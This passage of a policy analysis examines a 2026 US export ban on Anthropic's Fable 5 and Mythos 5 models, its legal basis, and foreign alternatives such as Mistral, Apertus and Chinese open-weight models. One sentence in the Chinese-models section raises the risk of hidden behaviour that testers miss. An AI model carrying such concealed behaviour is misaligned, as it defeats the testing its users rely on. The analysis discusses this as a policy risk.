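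Allies had little success in changing the order. The British prime minister's office spent a weekend seeking an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The EU raised the ban with the White House, and Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, also spoke to Anthropic (PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*). On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). No foreign organisation was in that first group.

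On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending a formal ban that had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Washington still influenced foreign access to Mythos because Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have it, even though a licence was "no longer required", according to the withdrawal letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

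Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere during the ban. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with the original Mythos Preview also kept access to it throughout (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Its export office can send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies the June order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

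It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations cover sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable's customers never receive them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's position weak on this point. The export office explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that foreigners might copy the model by training their own on its answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the programmer's code from it.

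The two provisions cited in the letter also fit the order poorly. One was a rule about military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other was a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but it still applies only if there is an export.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would support blocking particular answers better than blocking all foreign use. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

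One company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. A foreign government can't rely on doubts about an order's legality to protect its supply. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, and a judgment a year later would do little for a customer that had already lost its model.

### Mistral in the French armed forces

France has Mistral, a private company that publishes the weights of some of its models and sells others. In March 2025 the French armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a cooperation agreement with Mistral. The ministry said the aim was leadership and technological sovereignty for French defence.

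A larger deal followed on 16 December 2025, and the ministry announced it on 8 January 2026. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, can use Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD supervises the three-year agreement. Army Recognition (2026) lists its main purposes as data use, staff work and faster operational decisions. The ministry and Mistral also jointly research robotics and models that run inside equipment, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

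Mistral said the models would run entirely on France's own systems, not on foreign or commercial clouds (TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*). An American export order therefore couldn't switch them off, and neither could Mistral if they run without a connection to the company. After three years, France can keep using any open-weight model under its published licence, but its rights over a closed one depend on the contract. It needs Mistral for new versions of either.

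The French government also has more influence over Mistral than it could have over Anthropic. Mistral is subject to French law, and the French armed forces are probably a far more important customer to it than any single ministry is to a large American developer. That influence is limited because France has no other domestic developer of similar standing that it could threaten to switch to.

France probably gave up some performance, since the strongest models of 2026 were American or Chinese. It might still want Mythos to find flaws in military software.

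In late 2025 the French economy ministry and the government's central digital department also agreed to run a trial of Mistral Medium across several ministries, under the economy ministry's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). The trial commits them to much less than the military agreement does.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Anyone can download its two versions, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and use them commercially under a permissive licence (EPFL's *Apertus*). The team also published the training data and code, so others could continue the work if the universities stopped.

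Apertus is small enough for a modest public office to run. At two bytes per weight, the larger version needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card. Amazon's Ergo has almost 16 times as many weights as the larger Apertus. Users who don't want to run Apertus themselves can use it through the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom (2025), which hosts it on its own platform in Switzerland.

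Apertus's makers don't offer it as a replacement for Claude or ChatGPT. Imanol Schlag, the project's technical lead, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, added the ability to handle images and sound, and improved its reasoning and use of other software.

The best-documented government user is the canton of Ticino, which translates documents with Apertus in its own data centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the tool previously ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the canton preferred Apertus partly because its training data is public. The change shows that an office can easily replace one downloaded model with another when the task is narrow. The Federal Supreme Court and the city of Zurich have run pilots, according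 to an interview published by the IT company ti&m.

Governments elsewhere can build on Apertus too. AI Singapore, a national research programme, chose it for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the programme chose Apertus because researchers could see exactly what data had gone into it. That is a good reason for a research programme, but seeing the training data doesn't help a bank that needs the strongest available tool for finding flaws.

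### Chinese open-weight models

A foreign government that wants a more capable model than Apertus can download a Chinese one, an option US agencies mostly avoid. In July, Harriet Rees, a bank executive whom the British finance ministry appointed as an AI adviser, urged Britain, a close American ally, to build relationships with AI companies outside the United States, including Chinese and French ones. The British government has not said it will act on her advice.

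The June dispute gave some evidence of what such a model could do. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the findings that had alarmed Washington, so a British bank running Kimi on its own machines could have done that work throughout the ban. But Kimi could not have replaced Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

Uren argues that export bans on frontier models are largely pointless because strong open-weight models will soon give attackers similar tools. He says governments should spend their effort on better defences instead. His argument leaves out the interim, when a ban of a few weeks can still matter to a bank whose attackers already have a better model than it does.

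Using a Chinese open-weight model protects a country from an American order to cut off access, but the model may have hidden behaviour that testers miss. A government could reduce this risk by using the model only for work that people can check, such as searching government code for flaws. Letting the model fix those flaws without close review would be harder to justify.

### Whether the alternatives have won anything

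Anthropic's offer to ENISA is the best candidate for a concession. It came less than three weeks after the news of OpenAI's talks with the Commission, and OpenAI's offer may have made Anthropic more willing to make its own. But the Commission had also been asking for access directly, and Anthropic already planned in April to extend Mythos to European and British banks. Nobody involved has said that OpenAI's offer changed Anthropic's mind. Even if it did, the pressure came from another American company rather than from a European model.

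The end of the export ban is weaker evidence. Anthropic addressed the US government's complaint by training a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases and promising closer cooperation. Requests from Britain and the EU had no visible effect on the timing. Substitutes may have helped indirectly. Rozenshtein expected the US government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A loss of confidence among foreign customers would hurt the industry more if they could switch to other models.

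Mistral and Apertus have reduced the harm their users would suffer from losing American models. French officers and Ticino's translators could have kept working on 12 June with the same models as the day before. France and Switzerland do not seem to have used this reduced dependence to demand anything from an American developer, so their experience can't show whether such a demand would succeed.

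### Replacing a model across an economy

A government that replaces a model in its own offices chooses the new one, pays for the change and can order its staff to use it. If it excludes a company from the whole country, every business that uses the company's models has to choose a replacement and switch to it at its own expense. A regulator that threatens exclusion therefore needs substitutes that suit banks, hospitals and software firms, and enough computing power to run them.

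Suppose a country wants a foreign developer to let inspectors test its models, which would cost the developer 10 units a year. The country believes untested models harm it, and it can exclude them from government offices or from the whole economy. The numbers are invented.

| What the country excludes the developer from | Harm avoided | Cost to the country | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
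| Government offices | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Whole economy, few good substitutes | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Whole economy, businesses have tested substitutes | 30 | 25 | 40 |

The country can credibly threaten to drop the developer from its offices, but the developer would rather lose 2 than spend 10 on inspections. Exclusion from the whole economy would hurt the developer enough, but without good substitutes it would leave the country 70 worse off, so the threat isn't credible. It becomes credible only when businesses have substitutes ready, and then the developer is better off accepting the tests. A model that serves a few ministries well, as Apertus does in Ticino, supports only the threat in the first row, exclusion from government offices.

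The June ban was a mild form of exclusion for businesses, because they lost two models that were only three days old and could fall back on Opus 4.8 from the same supplier. Even so, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool and outside product that might call the blocked models, including software set to adopt the latest version automatically. They also had to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any industry regulations before sending the work to another model. If a country excluded Anthropic altogether, every business there using any version of Claude would have to make those checks.

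One of those businesses, Barclays, was running 120,000 client emails a day through Claude by November 2026 (PYMNTS, *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work*, 2026). If Barclays lost access to Claude with no other model ready, and its staff needed three minutes for each email, it would need 750 people working eight hours a day to handle them.

Britain has so far looked for ways to regulate AI companies without threatening to exclude them. Rohit Dhawan, one of the finance ministry's two AI advisers for banking, suggested designating them as "critical" suppliers to the financial sector, as Britain had just done with four American cloud companies. This would bring the AI companies under financial regulators. The government's plan for AI in finance also calls for a wider range of suppliers and avoids protectionism, according to the law firm CMS. If banks respond by regularly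 testing and using a second model, they will also make any later threat to exclude an AI company more credible.
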